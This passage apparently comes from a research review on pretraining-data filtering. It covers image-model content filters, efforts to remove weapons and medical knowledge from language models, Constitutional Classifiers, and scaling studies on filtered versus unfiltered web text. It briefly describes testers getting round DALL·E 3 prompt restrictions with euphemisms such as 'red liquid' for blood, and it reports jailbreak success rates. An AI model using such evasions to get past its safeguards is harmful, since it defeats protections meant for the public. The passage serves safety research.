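Many users objected. Some accused the company of censorship, and a moderator of a rival community told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Others complained about quality, including one quoted by Creative Bloq who argued that a model "can’t create something it has never seen before". The filter did not cause every change. Users also found that they could no longer imitate particular artists, which Mostaque attributed to a new text encoder, the part of the system that interprets prompts.

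The complaint about pictures of people was justified. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Within weeks, the company loosened the filter to reduce false alarms, continued training the model on the larger dataset and released it as version 2.1. It still excluded adult content, and it reported that the new version produced better anatomy and hands. This is a company's description of its own product, and nobody published a comparison in which only the filter changed. But the company had an incentive to defend its original filter, so its admission is fairly strong evidence that the filter made pictures of people worse.

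OpenAI moved in the same direction. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. It did this to increase the amount of training data and reduce the model's bias against generating women.

Even after OpenAI filtered the training data, an early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and other sexual content, and testers got around restrictions on prompts by using harmless descriptions, such as "red liquid" for blood. The model sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from prompts that didn't ask for them. The broad filters were looser by then, so these failures don't show what a stricter filter could have achieved. OpenAI also relied on several other safeguards, including a classifier that checks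 each finished picture. If it detects a problem, the system generates the picture again while steering away from sexual content. On a set of prompts designed to elicit suggestive pictures without asking for them, the released version produced them 0.7 percent of the time.

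## Can hazardous knowledge be filtered out without losing useful science?

In small models, hazardous knowledge can mostly be filtered out without losing useful science. Researchers have trained models that know almost no medicine but are only slightly worse at biology. The results for weapons knowledge are weaker. A filter that Anthropic tested in 2025 removed about a third of what its test could detect. An employee who works on the company's safeguards later wrote that a filter strong enough to prevent misuse would probably make models much less useful for science.

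### How facts differ from abuse

Toxicity filters remove documents based on how they are written, and the same style can appear in any subject. This is one reason they discard long, informative documents and make models worse at answering unrelated questions. A filter for hazardous knowledge removes documents based on their subject, so it should leave good prose, program code and history largely intact, and most of the useful knowledge lost should be in neighbouring subjects.

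Hazardous knowledge is hard to filter out because it is closely related to useful science. As Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a capability that helps one user cure a disease can help another synthesise one. Often there is no dangerous sentence to remove, only ordinary biology that someone could misuse. A fair test of filtering therefore has to measure biology and chemistry separately.

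### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Anthropic published the experiment in August 2025 as *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

The researchers first compared several kinds of classifier for finding the harmful text. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which they prompted to flag text that matched a written description of harmful content. A third method compared a model specialised in weapons text with an ordinary model. If the specialised model predicted a document much better, the document was probably about weapons. The methods that needed the least computing power were a simple classifier based on pairs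 of words and a search for names on a list of sensitive terms.

No labelled documents existed for comparing these methods, so Chen and colleagues generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version without refusal training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data, so they used the small model for that, alone and in two combinations with other methods.

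They then trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that the two datasets had the same number of training examples and differed only in content. Longpre and colleagues' toxicity experiments lacked this control.

Anthropic's headline result is a 33 percent reduction in harmful capability. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, which is only 2.9 points. But guessing alone scores 25 percent. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered one 5.8 points:

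$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filter therefore removed a third of the measurable knowledge. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If these margins are standard errors, the drop is about five times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

At the same threshold, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or the chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They chose this threshold after trying several, which may make the tradeoff look slightly better than it would in a new run. When they filtered more aggressively, performance dropped mainly in chemistry and biology, as expected from a filter that selects text by subject. The mathematics results were too noisy to show a clear effect.

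A bigger limitation of the experiment is that even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7 percent, which means it knew very little about the subject and the filter had little to remove. We can't tell from this result whether the same filter would remove a larger or smaller share of what a much stronger model knows. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, which they left to future work.

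A two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best classifier in the earlier comparison, slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to compare the classifiers, and that a written description may not capture what counts as harmful as well as labelled examples do. Adding the list of sensitive names didn't consistently help either, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the documents that contained them. A developer therefore can't choose a filter by its score on synthetic documents, and has to train models on the filtered data to find out how well it works.

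### Removing words instead of documents

Anthropic's and EleutherAI's filters both remove whole documents. Neil Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Alec Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that this is too coarse. Radford led the work on GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short phrases in a few of its English training documents. If a model can learn from such fragments, a document filter has to throw away a great deal of harmless text to catch them all. For example, one web page in their data is about hydroponic farming and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. A document filter must keep or drop the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the mention.

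The experiments tested two ways to filter out unwanted tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also masks the loss and replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Loss masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about the masked tokens from seeing them in context.

The researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. These models were too small to show any dangerous capability, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the knowledge to remove and biology as the neighbouring science to keep.

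#### Finding the medical words

Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents, because the same word can belong to different subjects. "Virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match recognisable topics. They identified 600 medical features in an existing Google model. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule let them label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only its last word.

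Running this tool on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word. Its F1 score was 0.894 on web documents, compared with 0.812 for a larger general-purpose model. Their document classifier scored higher, at 0.941, because judging a whole document is easier than judging each word.

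When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, which catches nearly all the medical text and still leaves enough for a large model to learn other subjects. But aggressive filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything. Coarser labels did less damage than random errors. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for each token.

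#### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford first compared the two approaches in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering removed less knowledge of biology at every level they tried. They measured knowledge of each field by how well the models predicted its research papers.

They then expressed the effect on medicine as a slowdown in training. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C$ reaches a loss $L$ on medical text, and an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with the smaller amount $C_0(L)$. Then

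$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. This means the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute.

These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because, under the training recipe they used, the best model size grows roughly with the square root of compute. After a 30-fold slowdown, a model with 1.8 billion parameters has about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model with 330 million. After a 7,000-fold slowdown, it has about as much as an unfiltered model with 20 million. The smallest model they describe has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure apparently relies on extending their trend line below the range they tested. It is less exact than the 30-fold figure, but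 the difference between the two is far too large to be an artefact.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford caution that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

#### What happened to medicine and biology

Loss tends to overstate the effect of a method that changes what the model learns to predict, so Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On open-ended health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, according to an AI judge. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Some were coherent but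 completely false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer. A filtered model may answer without any warning that it lacks knowledge of the subject, which would matter if members of the public asked it for advice.

Token filtering had little effect on the models' performance outside medicine. Scores on the biology questions in MMLU fell slightly, which is a small drop for a field so close to medicine. There was no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

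But medicine may be easier to filter out than weapons knowledge, because it is a large field with its own vocabulary and Rathi and Radford wanted to remove all of it. A developer worried about biological weapons wants to remove only a small part of virology, which shares most of its vocabulary with the rest. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their method is imprecise and hard to get right for dual-use information. Their classifier looks for text about a subject, which only roughly matches the text that teaches a model to do something.

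### Why filtered models learned to refuse

In the toxicity experiments, models trained on less abuse were worse at recognising it, and Li and colleagues found that including some toxic text in training made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. A model trained without medical text could similarly have trouble telling which questions are medical. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. They also measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model, and compared the results with those for RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper.

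| | Document filtering | Loss masking | Token removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slowdown in medicine | About 30-fold | More than 30-fold | Over 7,000-fold |
| Fine-tuning text needed to restore medicine | 1.5 times as much as RMU | 3 times | 13 times |
| Refusal of new health questions | Only slightly more often than ordinary questions | Slightly less often than the unfiltered model | Twice as often as the unfiltered model |

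Filtering improved refusals only when it removed tokens rather than whole documents. The token-filtered model refused far more health questions than the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Fine-tuning could restore the medical knowledge in every case, but this took more work after filtering than after unlearning. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Protection from RMU, an unlearning method, weakened fastest as models grew, so filtering's advantage over it increased.

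Rathi and Radford attribute the refusals to the filtered model having an easier task. Medical questions contain words it has hardly ever seen, so it only needs to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Abuse is harder to recognise because it consists mostly of ordinary words, which even a model trained on filtered text has seen in harmless contexts, so the model has to learn how people use them.

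They checked this by probing the models' internal activity. Filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if all medicine is equally unfamiliar to them. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all questions about the filtered subject, but not to refuse questions about one part of it while answering questions about another.

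The explanation also gives a reason for caution about filtering weapons knowledge. If a narrow filter removes hazardous virology and keeps the rest, a dangerous question may consist mostly of familiar words. This would make the problem more like toxicity, and refusals might be harder to teach. None of these experiments tested that case.

### Why Anthropic's safeguards staff preferred other methods

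Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. He posted this no later than the first half of 2026, because someone replying to him described an August 2025 paper as last year's work and referred to the second half of 2026 as still to come.

Wei granted that if a model doesn't know about a dangerous topic, jailbreaks and stolen model weights stop being a worry. But he reported that removing only the information directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but he thought success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He doubted that the reduction in risk was worth the loss to beneficial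 research.

He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering out the data that teaches this skill, but doing so didn't provide enough assurance. EleutherAI's experiments support the general worry, because its filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

Wei gave no figures and didn't identify the experiments he had in mind, but his account fits the results of Chen and colleagues better than it might seem to. They presented the loss of a third of a weak model's measurable knowledge as a success, and it did show that filtering can be selective. But two thirds of that knowledge remained, which matters more to someone who has to keep a much stronger model from helping to build a weapon. In both accounts, stricter filtering also makes models worse at chemistry and biology. Much of Wei's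 argument, however, consists of predictions about what models would lose under broader filters and how tools would weaken those filters, and nobody outside the company can check these predictions without published measurements.

#### The alternative also affects biologists

Wei preferred Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Staff can update such a classifier without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions for vetted organisations.

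These classifiers can also hinder useful science. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which staff quickly retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks. Wrongful blocking rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on some sets of questions, such as advanced biology, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. The company thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce the problem. Biologists can at least apply for an exemption from a classifier, but an exemption would not help if the model never learned the material because it was filtered out of the training data.

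#### Did Anthropic filter the data for Claude Opus 4?

Someone discussing Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already removed some weapons-related text from the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The aim was supposedly to keep the model below the threshold at which company policy requires stronger protections. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use CBRN weapons.

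Anthropic's documents neither confirm nor rule this out. Its *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but doesn't specify what the classification looked for. Anthropic uses nearly the same words for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The safeguards report lists the measures the company relied on to prevent misuse of Opus 4, including the real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, vetting of exempted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and a plan for responding quickly to new ones. It doesn't list a training-data filter. However, the public version is redacted, and the company could have filtered the data without relying on the filter as a safeguard.

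The test results don't settle the matter either. Anthropic found that Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, although Opus 4 had improved on several other biology tests. A filter could produce that pattern, but so could chance, and Anthropic considered the test's human grading unreliable.

If there was a filter, it didn't make the model safe enough to do without other protections. In another trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63 percent. All the participants made critical errors, and the improvement was below the level that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. But it was close enough to the company's limit for acceptable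 risk that staff could not rule out the need for stronger protections. The participants could also use Claude's research tools, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from what the model had learned and how much from what it could look up.

### O'Brien's reply and the case for separate models

Kyle O'Brien, who co-authored EleutherAI's study but was speaking for himself, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to change anyone's mind about filtering. He asked how much dual-use knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run the experiments or was extrapolating from simpler ones.

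His most practical question was what Anthropic had used to replace the documents it removed. O'Brien's team had found that adding extra copies of general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Their models of about 7 billion parameters scored close to chance on WMDP without a notable drop on MMLU's biology questions. How much filtering harms a model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences therefore depends partly on what the developer adds afterwards. Chen and colleagues also kept the amount of data constant, by drawing on a larger pool, but they don't report adding extra biology to replace what the filter removed.

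O'Brien conceded that multiple-choice tests have many limitations and that simple filters will probably be imprecise. His results support the view that a model can keep textbook biology while losing the knowledge that WMDP measures. They don't address Wei's concern about advanced research, since a scientist needs much more than textbook biology.

Some readers extended Wei's point about tools to argue that filtering seemed unnecessary. If a model can look up whatever it never learned, a developer already needs either a model that declines to do so or a monitor that stops it. Rathi and Radford still recommend filtering as one safeguard among several. They expect a model that lacks the background to have to reason at length in writing about a dangerous task, which gives a monitor more chances to detect the task.

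The argument about monitors also applies only to models that a company runs on its own servers. O'Brien had earlier made the case for filtering open-weight models, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, on the grounds that fine-tuning easily undoes their refusal training. In his reply to Wei, he accepted that people can reasonably disagree about the tradeoff for closed models like Claude, but argued that open-weight models still need something like filtering.

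#### One model for the public and another for scientists

For closed models, O'Brien proposed giving different users different models. A developer would train a model on filtered data, copy it near the end of training, and continue training the copy on the text the filter removed. Nearly everyone would use the filtered model, which might know biology up to the level of a first-year doctoral student. Biologists and others with a legitimate need could register to use the copy. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so they expect that a developer could add the missing knowledge later at reasonable cost, although an attacker would still find it expensive.

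Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published in July 2026, is more pessimistic about the cost. The company calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, and considers it prohibitively expensive to train a separate leading model for each group of users. That objection is weaker if the models are copies that branch off late in training rather than each being trained from scratch, though a company with several sensitive subjects would soon have many copies to train and maintain.

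Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, developed a method called GRAM to avoid this. They add a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. After training, the developer can delete the module from the public version and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, each kept or deleted, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

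Deciding which text counts as virology is still a problem, but a mistake does less harm than it does with filtering. If ordinary biology ends up in the virology module by accident, the public version loses it but the scientists' version keeps it.

In an experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language, deleting a subject's module removed the subject about as well as filtering it out of the training data, without making the model worse in general. Anthropic reports that GRAM matched filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and that the difference between having a module on and off grew with model size. These tests measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do useful scientific work. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products and acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled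 with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

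## Does training at larger scale make the choice of data matter less for capability?

Training at larger scale probably does make the choice of data matter less, but only far beyond the scale of current models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large enough language models, given enough training, performed better when trained on unfiltered web text than on filtered versions of it. They project that the same would happen with the whole of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that C4 is drawn from, at about 10^30 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a ten-thousandth of that. At current scales, careful selection still produces better models, and how strict it should be depends on the developer's compute.

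### What ALIGN compared

Jia and colleagues built ALIGN's training set of 1.8 billion image-text pairs by following the method used for an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, but dropped most of its cleaning steps. They kept only the filter for pornographic images and simple rules that excluded images that were very small or elongated and captions that were very short, very long, full of rare words or attached to more than ten images.

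They compared ALIGN with CLIP, a similar model for which OpenAI had collected data starting from a list of common visual concepts in Wikipedia. On Flickr30K, a standard retrieval test, ALIGN's first choice of picture for a caption was right 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for CLIP. The two were almost level at choosing a caption for a picture (88.6 and 88.0 percent) and at classifying photographs from ImageNet (76.4 and 76.2 percent). The noisy captions evidently hadn't kept ALIGN from matching CLIP, but the models also had different architectures, so these scores can't show how much the data contributed.

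In a more informative comparison within the project, Jia and colleagues trained small and large versions of the model on different datasets and measured how often each ranked a correct caption first on another retrieval test.

| Training data | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (3 million cleaned pairs) | 22.1% | 18.9% |
| A random tenth of ALIGN's data | 36.7% | 52.0% |
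| All of ALIGN's data | 37.4% | 55.4% |

The last tenfold increase in data added less than a point for the small model and 3.4 points for the large one. On the small clean dataset, the large model did worse than the small one because it began to overfit, matching its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. So a large supply of noisy data helped the larger model more.

### When selected data won

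Much of the evidence from 2023 and 2024 favoured careful data selection. The 2023 RefinedWeb paper showed that models trained only on thoroughly filtered and deduplicated web text could outperform models trained on the Pile, whose sources were hand-picked. The same year, Microsoft researchers trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens of selected code and textbook-style material. It solved about half the problems in a standard programming test, more than many much larger models did. But GPT-3.5 had written the textbook material, so phi-1 benefited indirectly from the enormous dataset used to train that model.

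DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark, gave a cleaner test. It fixed a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a set of training recipes, so participants in its main track competed only on which text they selected. The organisers' own selection, DCLM-Baseline, relied on a classifier that picked out text resembling good explanations and answers to instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 64 percent on MMLU, 6.6 points above the previous best model with open training data, and used 40 percent less compute to train.

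With limited compute, then, better data beat more data. But DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 1 percent of the pool, or 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer with a much larger budget would run out of new text and have to train on the same documents repeatedly.

### Why the best filter depends on the compute budget

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how much this repetition reduces accuracy. They trained CLIP-style models either on 128 million image-caption pairs or on only the 10 percent whose captions best matched their pictures according to an existing CLIP model, a selection method similar to the one used for LAION. They varied the length of training from 32 million to 640 million examples, counting repeats, and averaged the models' accuracy over 18 tasks.

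After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the one trained on unfiltered data. The lead shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, each filtered example had been used about 35 times, and each unfiltered example only three or four times.

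They explain the reversal with a formula for how data lose value. Suppose a model's error after $n$ examples is $y = an^b + d$, where $b$ is negative and a more negative value means more useful data. Then each repetition weakens $b$:

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $b_{k+1}$ applies when the model trains on an example for the $(k+1)$th time, and $\tau$ is the number of times the model must train on an example before it is half as useful. The benefit of one more example is proportional to $b$. If a good example starts out twice as useful as a mediocre one, after $\tau$ uses it is no more useful than a mediocre example the model has never trained on.

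Other filters followed the same pattern. Goyal and colleagues varied how much data a filter kept. Keeping the top 10 to 20 percent worked best for the shortest training runs, and keeping 40 percent worked best for the longest. They concluded that choosing a filter well requires knowing how much compute training will use.

The numbers don't apply directly to language models. CLIP-style models learn by comparing each pair with others, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues note that this could make the reversal come much later. Developers also usually make 30 to 40 passes over the same data when training CLIP-style models, but no more than three or four for language models.

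### When unfiltered web text wins

Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset would give the best language model if compute were no object. They define the value of a dataset $D$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the amount of training and $\ell$ the error of the resulting model. In practice, they kept increasing the size of the model and the length of training until the error stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

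They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as if it were the whole web. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. They applied five filters from the DataComp-LM project to the smallest sample.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
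| Repetition | Documents that don't repeat themselves too much | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of these and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text that is not duplicated and that a quality classifier rates highly | 2.1% |

They scored each model by its loss on C4, educational web pages and synthetic texts. These are all fairly clean, like the text that filters select, so the test if anything favoured models trained on filtered text.

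The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on unfiltered text as on text from the four looser filters, and showed no sign that it ever would. After enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on unfiltered text than on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point earlier. The DCLM-Baseline filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have put it at an unfair disadvantage, so Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens, but it still did worse than unfiltered text.

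They named the paper after Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that methods built on human expertise eventually lose to simple methods that use more computation. But five filters are a small sample of the possible ones. Each removed about half the text or more, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a much lighter filter, aimed only at the worst few percent, would beat no filter.

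#### Random strings and shuffled words

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first was documents made from a set of 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight random letters long. The second was extra web pages with their words in random order, with up to eight shuffled pages for every normal one.

The 15-million-parameter model did worse with either kind of junk, however long it trained. Larger models were almost unaffected by the random strings, and they learned from the shuffled pages. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, every model trained with shuffled pages did better than the one trained without them, except the eightfold version, which was still improving when training stopped. A page with its words out of order still contains some information. For example,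 if "France" and "Paris" often appear together, a model can learn that they are connected.

The researchers suggest that a large model can process junk separately from normal text, and a small one has to compromise between them. They prove a version of this for a very simple network that predicts outputs from inputs by linear algebra. If the data contain $\rho$ independent patterns with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_\rho$, and the network has room for $r$ of them, then

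$$\text{lowest possible error} = \sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho} \sigma_j^2 + \text{unavoidable noise}$$

When $r$ is small, patterns in the junk take space from useful ones. Once $r$ reaches $\rho$, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

The proof assumes that the network can identify the kind of data from the input. When it can't, junk data does harm. For example, the first word of a document doesn't show whether the rest will be shuffled, and the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage at that point. Mohri and colleagues expect the same of larger models, though it matters little in ordinary use.

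### How far away is the crossing point?

The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to win grows quickly with the size of the dataset. A model with 1 billion parameters had to go through the 670-million-token sample about once before it did better than it could on RefinedWeb's selection. It needed about three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token one. The usual estimate of the compute for a training run is

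$$C \approx 6NM$$

where $N$ is now the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats, and $M$ is again the number of parameters. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. By this formula, the crossing point for the 1-billion-parameter model moved from about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations to $6 \times 10^{20}$. The sample had become 15 times larger and the compute 150 times. Larger models needed fewer passes. A model with 80 million parameters would apparently never have reached a crossing point on the largest sample.

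Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens with two calculations. In one, they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the model DeepSeek V4. In the other, they assumed four passes through the data, because earlier work had found little benefit in repeating text more often. Both calculations put the crossing point near 10^30 operations. The agreement is reassuring, but both rest on the same measurements, and the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. They also projected the result for only one of the five filters, RefinedWeb.

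Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, but Anthropic did so in December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. For the largest current pretraining runs, Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 \times 10^{26}$. The gaps are therefore

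$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{26}} = 10{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{10^{30}}{5 \times 10^{26}} = 2{,}000$$

The first figure is a minimum for most Claude models, since they used less than 10^26 operations, a total that includes post-training according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" allows for larger models, and guessed that Anthropic's next one might take about $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. That would still be more than 600 times too few. Mohri and colleagues also cite a forecast of 10^29 for 2030, which would be ten times too few.

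Besides more compute, better algorithms and synthetic text could move the crossing point. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If these let a model learn more from each operation, unfiltered text might become the better choice sooner. Synthetic text could delay that point. Mohri and colleagues point out that it adds to the supply of good data, so developers wouldn't need the rest of the web until later.

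At 600 tokens per parameter, a developer today could use 10^26 operations to train a model with about 170 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. This is less than half of the crawl, so the developer must leave out most of the text anyway and has good reason to leave out the worst. But training only on DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, would take 26 passes. A filter as strict as RefinedWeb's would leave about 31 trillion tokens, enough to reduce this to about three passes. Real developers also have code, licensed text and other sources, which reduce the repetition. Still, this rough calculation suggests that the strictest filters of 2024 are already too strict for the largest models, unless developers combine the filtered text with other data.

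### Do other studies of filters and noise agree?

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues studied filters like the one behind DCLM-Baseline in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026, first released in 2025). Developers build such a filter by training a classifier to tell a small set of high-quality texts from ordinary web pages, then keep the web pages it scores as most like the high-quality texts. The researchers always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training, so they tested the conditions in which a filter should do best.

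In their models of 350 million parameters, stricter filters generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But they often made the models worse at predicting the high-quality texts themselves, in some cases worse than a model trained with no filter. The reason lies in what the classifier measures. Its score for a document $x$ rises with the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{LQ}}(x)}$$

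where the two terms are the document's probability among the high-quality texts and among ordinary web pages. A document can therefore score well mainly because it is unlike the rest of the web, even if it isn't typical of the high-quality texts.

This finding makes the result of Mohri and colleagues somewhat less certain, because it means that loss and benchmark scores can lead to different conclusions about the same filter. They relied mainly on loss, but they also tested their models on ARC-Easy and two sets of common-sense questions, where the trends were roughly the same but much noisier. The evidence that unfiltered text eventually works better is therefore stronger for predicting text than for answering questions.

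Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, support the claim that noise costs less as datasets grow. They added a term for quality to the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens:

$$L(N, D, Q) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}}$$

$Q$ is the share of clean examples, so $Q = 1$ gives the original formula. To estimate the constants, they trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4. In up to half of the examples, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. They found $\beta \approx 0.396$ and $\gamma \approx 0.401$.

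With these values, damaging half the examples raises the loss by about 0.31 at 100 million tokens, but by only 0.05 at 10 billion. The values also match the simplest theory of noise almost exactly. The theoretical exponent describes how noise reduces the *effective amount of data*, which the formula then raises to the power $\beta$, so the comparable figure is $\gamma / \beta \approx 1.01$. This means that a dataset with half its examples damaged is about as useful as its clean half alone. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models cope with noise better than theory predicts, because they compare their measured exponent of 0.4 directly with the theoretical one, which is at least 1.

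This fits well with the experiments on random strings. Under the formula, adding an equal amount of noise to a clean dataset doubles $D$ and halves $Q$, which leaves $D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}$ almost unchanged. The noise does little harm beyond wasting compute. However, Subramanyam and colleagues used only one size of language model, so they couldn't test whether larger models are less affected by noise.

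### What loss and benchmarks leave out

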